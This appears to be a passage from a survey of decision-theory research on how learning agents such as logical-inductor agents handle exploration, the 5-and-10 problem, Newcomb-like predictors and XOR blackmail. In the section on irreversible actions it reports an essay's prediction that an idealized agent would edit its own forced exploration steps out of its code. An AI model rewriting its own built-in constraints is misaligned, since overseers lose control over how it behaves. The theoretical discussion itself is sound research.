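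In general, the repair needs a schedule of steps f(1), f(2), f(3), ... such that the agent learns whether it explored on one step by roughly the time the next one comes. Each f(n) must also be computable in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues had already studied this condition, which they call good feedback, and proved that the average error of the prices tends to zero under it. The condition is easy to meet here because whether the agent explored is a fact about a finite computation. A deductive process that publishes the theorems of arithmetic will eventually settle this, and the schedule can be made sparse enough to wait.

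### Actions that cannot be undone

The case for density-zero exploration assumes that a bad action does harm only when the agent takes it. If one action destroys all future value, the agent must never take it, but this kind of exploration makes the agent take every action infinitely often. *Musings on Exploration* concludes that unlimited exploration in a world with irreversible traps guarantees catastrophe. Its examples are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

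Avoiding fatal actions conflicts directly with learning. Suppose exploring always means taking the fatal action, and the agent decides whether to explore independently at each step, starting at step 2. If it explores with probability 1/n at step n, its probability of surviving to step N is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N−1)/N = 1/N, which tends to zero. If it explores with probability 1/2^n, it has about a 58% chance of surviving forever, but it explores too little to stop a wealthy trader.

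The usual formal setting can't represent this danger, since each step has its own utility U_n, which doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions. The essay therefore recommends a different reason to explore. An agent should try an action when it believes that the action isn't a trap and that it will gain more from what it learns, over its remaining time, than it will lose by trying the action.

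The essay's model is AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI gives every computable hypothesis about its environment some probability, with more for simpler ones, and plans to maximize its expected total reward. By its own estimates, it does better without forced exploration steps. The essay predicts that any agent with such steps would edit them out of its own code for the same reason, but acknowledges that AIXI can get stuck as LIEDT did. Jan Leike and Hutter showed that if AIXI starts out giving enough probability to a world where any departure from a certain course of action means getting no reward ever again, it will follow that course forever and never find out that it was wrong.

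The essay offers two ways around this. The agent can ask a human when it suspects a trap, and it can look for evidence without trying the action, just as small nuclear tests show what a full arsenal would do. A commenter replied that such evidence may not exist. For example, physicists might need to know what a deliberate vacuum collapse would do when every informative experiment risked causing an uncontrolled one. Since no agent can be sure of avoiding every trap, the commenter aimed only for one that acts optimally given its own beliefs.

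Another commenter thought forced exploration was less dangerous than it sounds, because an agent can learn mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents. A reasoner with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one of size 10^999 choosing between the two bills and see what happens when it takes the 10. Only a few agents in the whole sequence would then explore disastrously. The essay's author replied that learning from others doesn't make an agent explore any less, since the rule still calls for infinitely many exploration steps.

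A third commenter doubted that agents would remove their exploration steps, since an agent might see that it needs them to reason about the actions it does not take.

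## Estimating untaken actions without forced exploration

Forced exploration gives an agent evidence about actions it has reason to avoid, but only by making it take them. Several researchers have looked for a way to estimate the value of untaken actions without forcing the agent to explore.

### Training an inductor on earlier choices

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, does away with conditioning on the action. His agent uses a universal inductor, a logical inductor that receives no theorems and is a full probability distribution over infinite bit strings at every stage. The agent runs the market once for each available action and tells the traders which action to assume. At step n it does the following:

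1. It recomputes what the agents at all earlier steps did, and the prices they used.
2. For each action a, it asks every trader how it would trade if the agent took a. These trades produce a separate set of beliefs for that action, P_n[a].
3. It works out the expected utility of each action from that action's own beliefs and takes the best one.
4. Only the beliefs for the action it took go into the history. A trader's budget at later steps depends on how its trades for the actions actually taken turned out.

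The agent's beliefs for the actions it takes, P_1[a_1], P_2[a_2] and so on, form a universal inductor that efficient traders cannot exploit even if they see those actions. The agent also never divides by the small probability of an action, so it avoids the unreliable ratios that misled LIEDT.

The guarantee does not cover beliefs about untaken actions. Suppose a rich trader predicts a payoff of 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 bill and 0 if it takes the $10 bill. The agent takes the $5 bill, and only the trader's correct prediction about that action affects its budget, so the trader keeps its money and its influence over the beliefs about the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen warns that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

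### Promises in place of conditional probabilities

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not ask what reward an untaken action would have given. At each step, their agent chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward r_n between 0 and 1, which is defined only for the chosen option. The agent also estimates this reward in advance as e_n. A hypothesis is any procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward h_n.

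The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of e_n − r_n over the first N steps tends to zero or less as N grows.
- **Coverage.** Take any hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all those computable within some time limit. If its promise exceeds the agent's estimate on only finitely many steps, the agent owes it nothing. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by taking the option it recommended. The hypothesis's record, the sum of r_n − h_n over the tests, must fall without limit, as measured on the steps where it outpromises the agent.

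Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, since no promise can exceed 1, but it overestimates if its rewards are lower. An agent can avoid overestimating by always taking the $5 bill and estimating 0.5, but it then fails the coverage condition.

The hypothesis "take 10, promise 1" shows why. If the agent's estimate were below 1 infinitely often, the hypothesis's record would fall without limit. But taking 10 always gives a reward of exactly 1, so the record stays at zero on any set of tests. The agent must therefore estimate 1 on all but finitely many steps. Since it does not overestimate, its average reward must tend to 1, so it takes 10 on all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

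Oesterheld and his co-authors prove this more generally. If one option always gives a reward of at least L_n when the agent takes it, and both the option and L_n are efficient to compute, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L_n. The agent doesn't need a proof that the option gives this much, so the result also covers the cases that Eisenstat considered the real difficulty.

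### An auction that meets the criterion

One can construct such an agent by holding an auction at every step. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance at each step. For example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²) at step n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without bound, while the total handed out per step tends to zero.

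Suppose the auction for the two bills has only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 is "take 5, promise 0.5" and hypothesis 2 is "take 10, promise 1". Both start with nothing, and ties go to hypothesis 1.

| Step | Bid to take 5 | Bid to take 10 | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 | 1 |
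| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

At step 5 the second hypothesis pays 0.52 and gets back 1, which leaves it with enough wealth to bid its full promise from then on.

The wealthy trader from the earlier construction has no cheap strategy here, because the auction involves no conditional contracts. It can stop the agent taking 10 only by outbidding the hypothesis that recommends 10. Suppose a rival starts with 100 units of wealth, recommends 5 and promises 1. Every time it wins, it pays 1 and gets back 0.5, so after about 200 wins it can no longer afford to bid 1.

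The auction provably meets both conditions. The winners' wealth never goes below zero, so their total losses cannot exceed the total allowance. With the allowance above, that total is about 24 units over the first million steps, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 per step on average. For coverage, suppose a hypothesis outpromised the agent infinitely often but won only finitely many auctions. Its allowance would eventually bring its wealth above 1, and it could then bid its full promise and win, which is a contradiction. A hypothesis can outpromise the agent only when its wealth is less than its promise, so one that does so infinitely often must have lost nearly all of its growing allowance on tests.

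The agent has to compute for slightly longer than the hypotheses it judges. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could promise a reward of 1 and always recommend a different option, so the agent would never test it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this requirement if it keeps facing at least two options with an estimate below 1. Their auction comes close to this limit, multiplying the hypotheses' computing time by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

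This agent still explores, but it does so to test hypotheses that outpromise it. Suppose the $10 bill paid 0.8 and the $5 bill 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 bill and promises 0.9 would outpromise the agent forever, so the agent would have to test it infinitely often. But once the accurate bid for the $10 bill is in place, each test costs the hypothesis at least 0.4, so its allowance covers only a few dozen tests in the first million steps. Irreversible actions are still dangerous, because a hypothesis can recommend a fatal action and promise a high reward.

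### Why the promises are needed

A simpler rule would test several policies and keep the one that earned the most. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this fails when some steps offer better options than others. Suppose the options alternate between {0.1, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}, where each number is the reward for choosing that option. If the agent tests "take the larger number" only on the first kind of step, it earns 0.4 each time. If it tests "take the smaller number" only on the second kind, it earns 0.6 each time, so the worse policy looks better.

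Choosing tests at random would remove this bias, but the authors don't want a theory of rationality to depend on the agent having random numbers its environment cannot predict. Promises remove the bias without randomness. "Take the larger number" can promise 0.4 on the first kind of step and 0.9 on the second. Both promises hold whenever the agent tests it, so the agent cannot reject it forever.

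### Bets on digits that the agent cannot predict

A bounded agent also needs to estimate the value of options whose payoffs it cannot compute. Suppose that at step n it can take either a sure reward x_n or a reward equal to the 2^n-th binary digit of pi. If it cannot predict these digits better than chance, it should take the digit when x_n is below 0.5 and the sure reward when it is above 0.5.

A BRIA learns to do this, as two kinds of hypothesis show:

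1. "Take the sure reward, promise x_n" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least x_n on all but finitely many steps.
2. "Take the digit, promise 0.49" earns 0.5 on average when tested, because the agent cannot pick out steps on which the digit is more likely to be 0. Its record rises without limit, so the agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or more. The same holds for 0.499 and for any promise below 0.5.
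3. In the limit, the estimate is therefore at least the larger of x_n and 0.5. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must match this, and it can achieve that only by choosing correctly on nearly every step.

The general theorem covers any option whose payoffs look random to the agent, meaning that no method within the agent's computing power can pick out an infinite set of steps on which the payoffs average something other than their stated means. If those means can be computed efficiently, the agent earns at least their average in the long run. Applying the theorem to pi requires assuming that its digits look random to the agent. Oesterheld and his co-authors know of no result on whether the n-th digit can be guessed better than chance in less time than it takes to read through n digits.

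### Two such agents in a game

The third main result concerns two BRIAs playing the same game against each other at every step. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players receive 0.75 if they both cooperate and 0.25 if they both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and the other player 0. Each player gets 0.25 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends defecting. Learning methods that minimise regret also end up defecting.

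The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues states that two BRIAs can converge to nearly any pattern of play in which each player receives more than it could guarantee alone. Here a player can guarantee 0.25 by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies. The proof constructs a suitable pair of agents:

1. On 90% of steps, chosen unpredictably, both cooperate and neither tests any hypothesis. Both always estimate 0.6.
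2. On the other steps, one player tries one of its two actions while the other player takes the action that is worst for it, which in this game is always to defect. The first player uses these steps to test every hypothesis that recommends its action and promises more than 0.6.
3. A hypothesis such as "defect, promise 0.9" therefore earns only 0.25 whenever a player tests it, and its record falls by 0.65 each time.
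4. Each player earns at least 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 on average, so neither overestimates.

Making the testing steps rarer brings the players as close to full cooperation as desired. This differs from the folk theorems for repeated games, where players cooperate now to protect later payoffs, because a BRIA aims only at the reward of the current step.

The theorem shows that such agents can reach a wide range of outcomes. By the same argument, two BRIAs can defect on 99% of steps and cooperate on the rest, since each would then receive 0.255 on average. But a BRIA that covers at least the simplest fixed recommendations receives, in the long run, at least what it could guarantee alone.

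### What the theory drops

A BRIA never computes the probability of its own action or an expected utility conditional on an action. It therefore never divides by the small probability of a rare action, but it also has no estimate of the reward an untaken option would have given. In the game above, the theory defines no reward for defecting on a cooperative step, and the agents' tests never produce the reward of 1 that an observer might say defecting would have given.

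Oesterheld and colleagues dropped these rewards deliberately. They describe a choice between a safe option with a reward of 0.5 and a second option whose reward is 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every mathematical truth would know both rewards and take the larger, but its choice would then make that knowledge false. A BRIA avoids this contradiction. It receives 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the safe one on nearly every step. It does badly when measured by regret, because the option it leaves always seems to be worth 0.5 more.

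One drawback of giving up these estimates is that the agent assigns no probabilities to mathematical statements. "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" leaves open whether a stronger criterion could give the agent the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor, and conjectures that an inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA.

The theory also covers only single decisions. To carry out a plan that yields its reward after several steps, a hypothesis would need to win the auction at each step, and a rival could outbid it at an essential one. Selling whole plans in advance would avoid this, but an early buyer could keep its plan in place even after a better one appeared.

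### Conditional oracles

Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* keeps conditional probabilities but changes the device that supplies them. An evidential agent that reasons about a world containing itself seems to need an endless calculation, because each possible world contains the same agent doing the same reasoning. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this loop by correctly answering questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

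A reflective oracle alone doesn't solve the 5-and-10 problem. If the agent is certain to take 5, the value of taking 10 is undefined, and the oracle may give any answer about it. If it answers that 10 is worse, the agent takes 5, and the oracle remains correct. But Taylor noticed that this outcome is unstable, because if the agent had even a tiny chance of taking 10, the oracle would have to report the true value of 10, and the agent would take 10.

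A conditional oracle compares two conditional probabilities, such as the chance of winning given each action. Taylor treats its answers as random and considers distributions that give every possible set of answers some positive probability. Her version of the problem assigns a utility of 1 to the $10 bill and 0 to the $5 bill, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Under any such distribution, the agent takes each bill with positive probability, so both conditional probabilities are defined.
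2. The chance of winning is 1 given the $10 bill and 0 given the $5 bill. The correct answer to the agent's question is therefore always "take 10", however small the probability of either action.
3. A distribution counts as reflective only if it is a limit of correct answers about such distributions (or a mixture of such limits), as they come ever closer to the distribution itself. Since every correct answer along the way is "take 10", so is the limit.

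Taylor proves that at least one reflective distribution exists and that the agent takes 10 under all of them. The agent never explores. Small probabilities of exploring appear only in the definition of a correct answer, much as game theorists define "trembling hand" equilibria by asking which strategies remain optimal when players have a tiny chance of making a mistake.

With three or more actions, the result is weaker. Taylor splits the decision into a chain of two-way choices, in which each agent but the last either takes an action or passes control to the next. Suppose the first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control, and the second can take 0.5 or 1. The second agent may settle on 0.5 because, in the nearby distributions, the first agent is more likely to take 0 when the second takes 1. This can happen even though the first agent never takes 0 in the limit.

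A computable agent cannot simply replace the oracle with a logical inductor. Taylor's argument requires the conditional estimate to be exactly right whenever the action has positive probability. Unless exploration keeps that probability from falling too fast, an inductor's estimate may be far off, as the wealthy trader's construction showed. Taylor lists combining the oracle with logical uncertainty as an open question.

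More recent work has narrowed the gap between what oracles and computers can do without closing it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Limit-computable means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but the program may never be able to tell that it has settled. An agent that must act at stage n could therefore act on a guess that later changes.

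*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also relies on reflective oracles. Its agents predict their own actions along with their observations and choose by evidential reasoning. If an agent gives some probability to the true description of the world and itself, its predictions about what actually happens converge to the truth. Its choices then approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds nearly optimally to its own beliefs. An agent can still have false beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, an agent that always takes $5 because it believes the $10 bill is worthless correctly predicts its own actions and observations, and it chooses the best option by its own estimate.

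## Testing the agent against predictors

Exploration solves the 5-and-10 problem because a $10 bill is worth $10 whatever anyone expected the agent to do. Agents that learn by exploring behave unexpectedly when part of the payoff depends on a prediction of their choice, as in Newcomb's problem. LIEDT can learn to take both boxes, although one would expect an evidential agent to take only one. LICDT is meant to imitate causal decision theory, but it can learn to pay an extortionist whom a causal reasoner would refuse.

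### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

Suppose the predictor runs the same logical inductor as the agent. It puts a prize worth 10 in the opaque box with probability P_n(one box), which is the inductor's price for the sentence "the agent takes only the opaque box". The transparent box holds 1. Subtracting 1 from every payoff changes no comparison and gives

U_n is 10 × P_n(one box) − 1 if the agent takes one box, and 10 × P_n(one box) if it takes both.

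An agent earns 9 if it reliably takes one box and 0 if it reliably takes both. It could earn 10 by taking both when the predictor expected it to take one, but it cannot do this regularly, because traders would learn to bet on its taking both. It therefore does best to take one box reliably.

LIEDT nevertheless converges to taking both boxes on every step except exploration steps:

1. Write p for P_n(one box). The inductor's prices become accurate for claims about its own computation, so it comes to know p.
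2. Exploration keeps the probability of each action from falling much below ε/2, so the conditional expectations become accurate too. The value of taking one box tends to 10p − 1, and the value of taking both tends to 10p.
3. These differ by 1, whatever p is. Once each estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, the agent ranks taking both boxes higher.
4. From then on it takes one box only when exploring. With ε at 1%, p falls to about 0.5%, and the agent earns about 0.045 per step on average.

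The agent gradually learns the wrong behavior. If it starts out taking one box almost every time, the opaque box is nearly full. When exploration makes it take both boxes, it earns 1 more than usual, so it learns to take both more often. This lowers p and empties the opaque box.

| Price of "the agent takes one box" | Payoff from taking one box | Payoff from taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8.95 | 9.95 |
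| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5% | −0.95 | 0.05 |

The agent always compares two numbers from the same row and picks the action with the larger one. To see that reliably taking one box is better, it would have to compare the first number in the top row with the second number in the bottom row. LICDT makes the same choice for the same reason, since p does not change when the agent explores.

Garrabrant sets up the same problem with the two bills. He sets the utility to (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5))/1000, so the agent gains slightly more by taking the $10 bill, but far more if the predictor was confident that it would take the $5 bill. Reliably taking the $5 bill yields a utility of 0.105, compared with 0.01 for reliably taking the $10 bill, yet the agent converges to taking the $10 bill on nearly every step.

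### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument also applies to games. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives each 0.25, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. Suppose LIEDT plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it by cooperating with the probability p that the inductor assigns to LIEDT cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 0.75p to LIEDT, and defecting is worth 0.25 + 0.75p.

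If LIEDT starts out cooperating, the opponent cooperates too. An exploratory defection, which the opponent has not predicted, earns LIEDT 1 instead of 0.75, so LIEDT learns to defect. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too, and both end up with 0.25. LIEDT never attributes the loss to its own switch to defecting, because at every step the opponent's behavior depends on p, which is the same whichever action LIEDT takes.

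The forum post *Predictable Exploration* describes NicerBot, an opponent designed to reward cooperation. NicerBot estimates the other player's probability of cooperating and cooperates with a slightly higher probability, so two NicerBots push each other towards cooperation. A player who could make its cooperation predictable would do well against NicerBot, but LIEDT and LICDT both defect against it.

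Two logical inductors can also play each other. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts an older result about players who learn from their opponents' past moves. If the inductors have similar strength and play the same game repeatedly, their play converges to a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game. In such an equilibrium, an imaginary mediator privately recommends a move to each player, and neither can gain by ignoring it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The result requires similar strength because, in a guessing game such as matching pennies, a much stronger inductor could simulate the weaker one and work out which move it values most.

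Boundedly rational inductive agents can avoid this outcome, because they may test defection only on steps when the other player defects. LIEDT explores on steps that neither player can foresee, so it defects against opponents who expected cooperation.

*Predictable Exploration* attributes the failure to this unpredictability. Exploration shows the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but the payoff in these problems depends on what others expect. Exploring on a schedule that everyone can foresee would not reliably fix this, because the agent's own inductor would foresee it too. The agent would again be conditioning on actions it is almost sure not to take, so its estimates could be badly wrong. Scheduled cooperation would not help in the prisoner's dilemma either, because an opponent who knows the agent is about to cooperate can defect.

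### Self-knowledge and ratifiable choices

An outside observer who watched many agents play Newcomb's problem would find that those who take one box are richer, so to the observer, an agent's action is evidence about the contents of the box. LIEDT already knows p, and the contents depend on its behavior only through p, so its action gives it no further evidence about them. Philosophers say that p screens off the action from the contents.

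The usual claim that evidential agents take one box assumes that the agent lacks this knowledge. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, an essay on the same forum, describes a common way to get this textbook answer, which is to add the output of the agent's algorithm to the causal graph as a common cause of the agent's action and of any simulation of the agent. An evidential agent that is unsure of this output treats its own action as evidence about the simulation. The essay argues that an agent with enough self-knowledge in effect already knows the output, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes and defecting.

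This has a precedent in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable choice, which he introduced in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (recounted in Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once the agent is confident of making it. Jeffrey proposed the condition to bring evidential decision theory into line with causal decision theory where the two disagree.

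An action is ratifiable if an agent sure of taking it expects no other action to do better. Taking one box is not ratifiable when the predictor shares the agent's beliefs. An agent sure of taking one box expects that box to be full, so it expects 10 from taking both boxes and 9 from taking one. Taking both is ratifiable, because an agent sure of doing so expects the predictor's box to be empty and would lose 1 by leaving the other box. A logical inductor learns what its agent does, so an agent that settles on one action must settle on a ratifiable one.

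Some problems have no ratifiable action. In matching pennies against an opponent who predicts well, an agent confident of playing heads would prefer tails, and vice versa. The only stable state is an even chance of each. The agent then does not know which side it will play, but knowing the odds is enough to screen off a prediction made from the same odds.

### The same limit in simpler learning agents

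Agents without logical inductors run into the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. These agents keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Their environments respond to the agent's policy, which is its set of probabilities for choosing each action, as well as to the actions it takes.

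Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer of self-driving cars randomly picks a careful or an aggressive driving style each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. The careful days might have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if all its cars always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and cut in front of them, so the experiment would overstate the benefits of careful driving.

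Bell and his co-authors prove that if such an agent converges to a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the agent takes the action it estimates to be best with a probability that tends to 1, and that its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. In practice, the second assumption requires the agent to explore forever. If the agent converged to a policy under which some other action had a higher expected reward, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy.

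In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box, and the other box always contains 5. The agent's policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is always to take only the opaque box, which earns 10. The only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, which earns 5.

If the agent eventually stops exploring, it only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it keeps taking give the same reward. Any policy of repeating a single action, such as always taking one box, meets this condition. So an agent may keep taking one box because it never learns that taking both would add 5, but an agent facing the two bills may also keep taking $5 because it never learns that the other bill is worth more.

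The theorem does not determine which ratifiable policy the agent reaches, or whether it reaches one. Suppose the agent plays a game against a copy of its own policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, although always choosing a gives twice the reward. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards change continuously with the policy, but some agents cannot converge to it.

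In an old puzzle called Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict its policy, waits in the city where he expects to find it. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always gives its favorite action a probability near 1 can never settle on this policy. A softmax agent, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, can mix its actions smoothly. In a version where Death sometimes spares part of the reward in Aleppo, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and softmax agents in the experiments reliably learned it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. For another problem with three actions, there is a proof that softmax agents almost surely never converge.

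Philosophers still dispute whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, so these results may not be a simple failure of the agents. Someone who favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can accept that the agent ends up poor and still say that it chose correctly at each step. An engineer who cares about the total reward will find this defense less reassuring.

One alternative is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and his co-authors cite earlier work in which learners of this kind converge to the best policy among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows this suggestion. Its agent plans by a lower expectation, roughly the lowest expected reward among the models it considers possible, and is meant for simple Newcomb-like problems as well as ordinary ones.

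### A predictor who knows the choice

Suppose the predictor has enough computing power to calculate P_n(S_n), and so knows what the agent will do, even when it explores. The opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes it alone, so taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 0. Because the payoff depends only on the action, LIEDT and LICDT both learn to take one box.

The predictor need not be perfect for the agents to take one box. If it calculates the agent's choice and then makes a random error 1% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 and taking both is worth 0.1. If it instead calculates the choice on only a random fraction q of steps and uses the inductor's price on the rest, taking one box is worth 10q − 1 more than taking both, so both agents take one box if q is above 10%. The result depends on whether the predictor has information about the action that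 the inductor lacks.

Bell and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They think their own version, where the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions, is more realistic for computer programs.

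LICDT takes one box here, although causal decision theory takes both. Exploration cannot break the link between the agent's action and the contents of the opaque box, because the predictor foresees the exploration too. When exploration makes the agent take both boxes, it finds the opaque box empty. A drug trial would have a similar problem if someone who knew the random assignments in advance gave one group a second drug.

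### XOR blackmail

LICDT gains from this mistake in Newcomb's problem but loses from it in a problem called XOR blackmail. XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The investor's letter that Soares and Fallenstein used against evidential decision theory has this structure. *Termite dilemma*, a short forum entry, retells the problem with a landlord and an infested building. It objects to the name XOR blackmail because the case is not blackmail in the usual sense.

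In the version for logical inductors, a disaster costs 2 and paying costs 1. The disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and the agent cannot predict it any better than that. An honest researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent sends a letter asking for money if and only if either the disaster is happening or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

| Policy | Disaster (1% of steps) | No disaster (99% of steps) | Average |
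|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when a letter comes | no letter, lose 2 | letter, lose 1 | −1.01 |
| Refuse when a letter comes | letter, lose 2 | no letter, lose nothing | −0.02 |

The disaster is equally common under both policies, so an agent that pays loses about fifty times as much and gets nothing in return. A causal agent refuses, because paying does not prevent the disaster. But LICDT converges to paying whenever a letter comes, except when it explores:

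1. The deductive process tells the inductor that a letter has come.
2. If exploration then makes the agent pay, the second condition holds, so the first must be false. There is no disaster, and the agent loses 1.
3. If exploration makes the agent refuse, the disaster must be happening, and the agent loses 2.
4. The inductor learns both facts, so the expected utilities conditional on exploring tend to −1 and −2. The agent pays.

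The researcher who proved this also stated, without proof, that LIEDT pays a perfect predictor too, and that both agents refuse to pay a fallible one. The second claim is easy to understand if "fallible" means that the predictor knows only the inductor's price for the agent's paying. The agent's actual response then carries no information about the disaster, so refusing saves 1.

### When the agent treats a predictor as an effect

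*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* belongs to a series of essays that proposes the "law of logical causality" to describe this behavior. Under this law, if learning that an event has happened would change the probability the agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of that action.

The law fits all the cases so far. When the predictor shares the agent's inductor, opening the opaque box would tell the agent nothing new about its choice, so the agent treats the contents as fixed. When the predictor knows the choice, a full box would reveal that the agent is about to take one box, so the agent treats the contents as something it controls. After a letter arrives, news of the disaster would reveal that the agent is about to refuse, so the agent acts as if refusing would cause the disaster.

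This follows from the way LICDT learns. An agent that treats its explorations as randomised experiments will conclude that anything correlated with them is an effect, and it has no way to discover that something predicted them. The law is still informal, and it does not turn every correlation into an effect. For example, a gene might cause both a fondness for smoking and cancer. An agent that already knows its own tastes and its own decision learns nothing about its action from the gene, so it can treat the gene as a cause.

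A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration as an attempt to cut every link between the agent's action and whatever might predict it. If a link survives, the agent concludes that its action must be the cause. Exploration cuts both harmful and valuable links if it can. This helps in matching pennies, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can remove the link that lets a partner see that the agent will cooperate.

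### Refusing for the wrong reason

The result that LICDT pays depends on the exploration rule, as the researcher who proved it later noticed. Under the threshold rule, which forces any action whose probability is below ε, both agents can end up refusing to pay. The argument requires the disaster to be much rarer than exploration, so let ε be 1% and let the disaster happen on one step in 100,000.

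Suppose the agent paid on at least 1% of steps. Letters come only when the agent would pay or when there is a disaster, so at least 99.9% of letters would lead to payment. The inductor would learn this and, on seeing a letter, give refusal a probability of about 0.1% or less. Since this is below ε, the threshold rule would force the agent to refuse. But then letters would come only in disasters, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore pays on fewer than 1% of steps, and on most steps the predictor finds that it would refuse and sends no letter.

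The agent is right to refuse, but it refuses for the strange reason that it is so confident of paying that the rule forces it to do the opposite. If the disaster were as common as exploration, as in the 1% example with an ε of 1%, disasters could account for half the letters and the argument would fail.

The same rule makes the agent do badly in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing it full, will take just that box. Suppose the agent saw a full box infinitely often. It would take just that box every time, so the inductor would become almost certain that it does so whenever the box is full. The probability of taking both would then fall below ε, and the rule would force the agent to take both. The predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box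 only finitely many times, and after that the large box is always empty.

The threshold rule does badly here because a perfect predictor responds to what the agent would do after one particular observation. A single forced action in that situation loses the agent the prize, even if the action never takes place. The researcher thought other ways of exploring do only a little better.

### When the two agents should agree

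LICDT and LIEDT behave alike in every problem so far, although causal and evidential decision theory disagree about most of these cases. The researcher who analysed them suggested that they behave alike in "fair" decision problems generally, and defined these by two long-run conditions. First, if two agents' action probabilities tend to the same values, each action must come to have the same expected utility for both agents. Second, an action must be worth the same whether the agent chooses it or takes it to explore.

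If the expected utilities also change continuously with the action probabilities, the problem has at least one equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the payoffs it produces. Whenever LICDT or LIEDT converges on such a problem, it converges to an equilibrium. But either agent might fail to converge, or they might converge to different equilibria, as in the game where a and b are both stable.

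The precise conjecture covers a narrower class of problems, in which the payoff at step n depends only on the action taken and the probabilities that P_n gives to the actions, and varies continuously with those probabilities. Newcomb's problem with a shared inductor belongs to this class. The conjecture is that if LICDT can converge to some mixture of actions using one logical inductor, then LIEDT can converge to the same mixture using some logical inductor, and vice versa. It has been proved only in the simplest case, the one with fixed payoffs described earlier. The general case is hard because nobody has a good description of when these agents converge, or to what. Proving that either agent performs well is hard for the same reason.

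The definition of fairness was provisional. It measures an agent's action probabilities with the agent's own inductor, so whether a problem counts as fair can depend on which inductor the agent runs. The condition on exploration prevents a problem from rewarding an agent according to its reasons for acting, which could put one decision theory at a disadvantage. More basically, both agents need the condition because they estimate the results of actions they avoid from what happens when they explore. The estimate is useless if exploring an action has different results from choosing it.

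## Testing the agent in a world that punishes exploration

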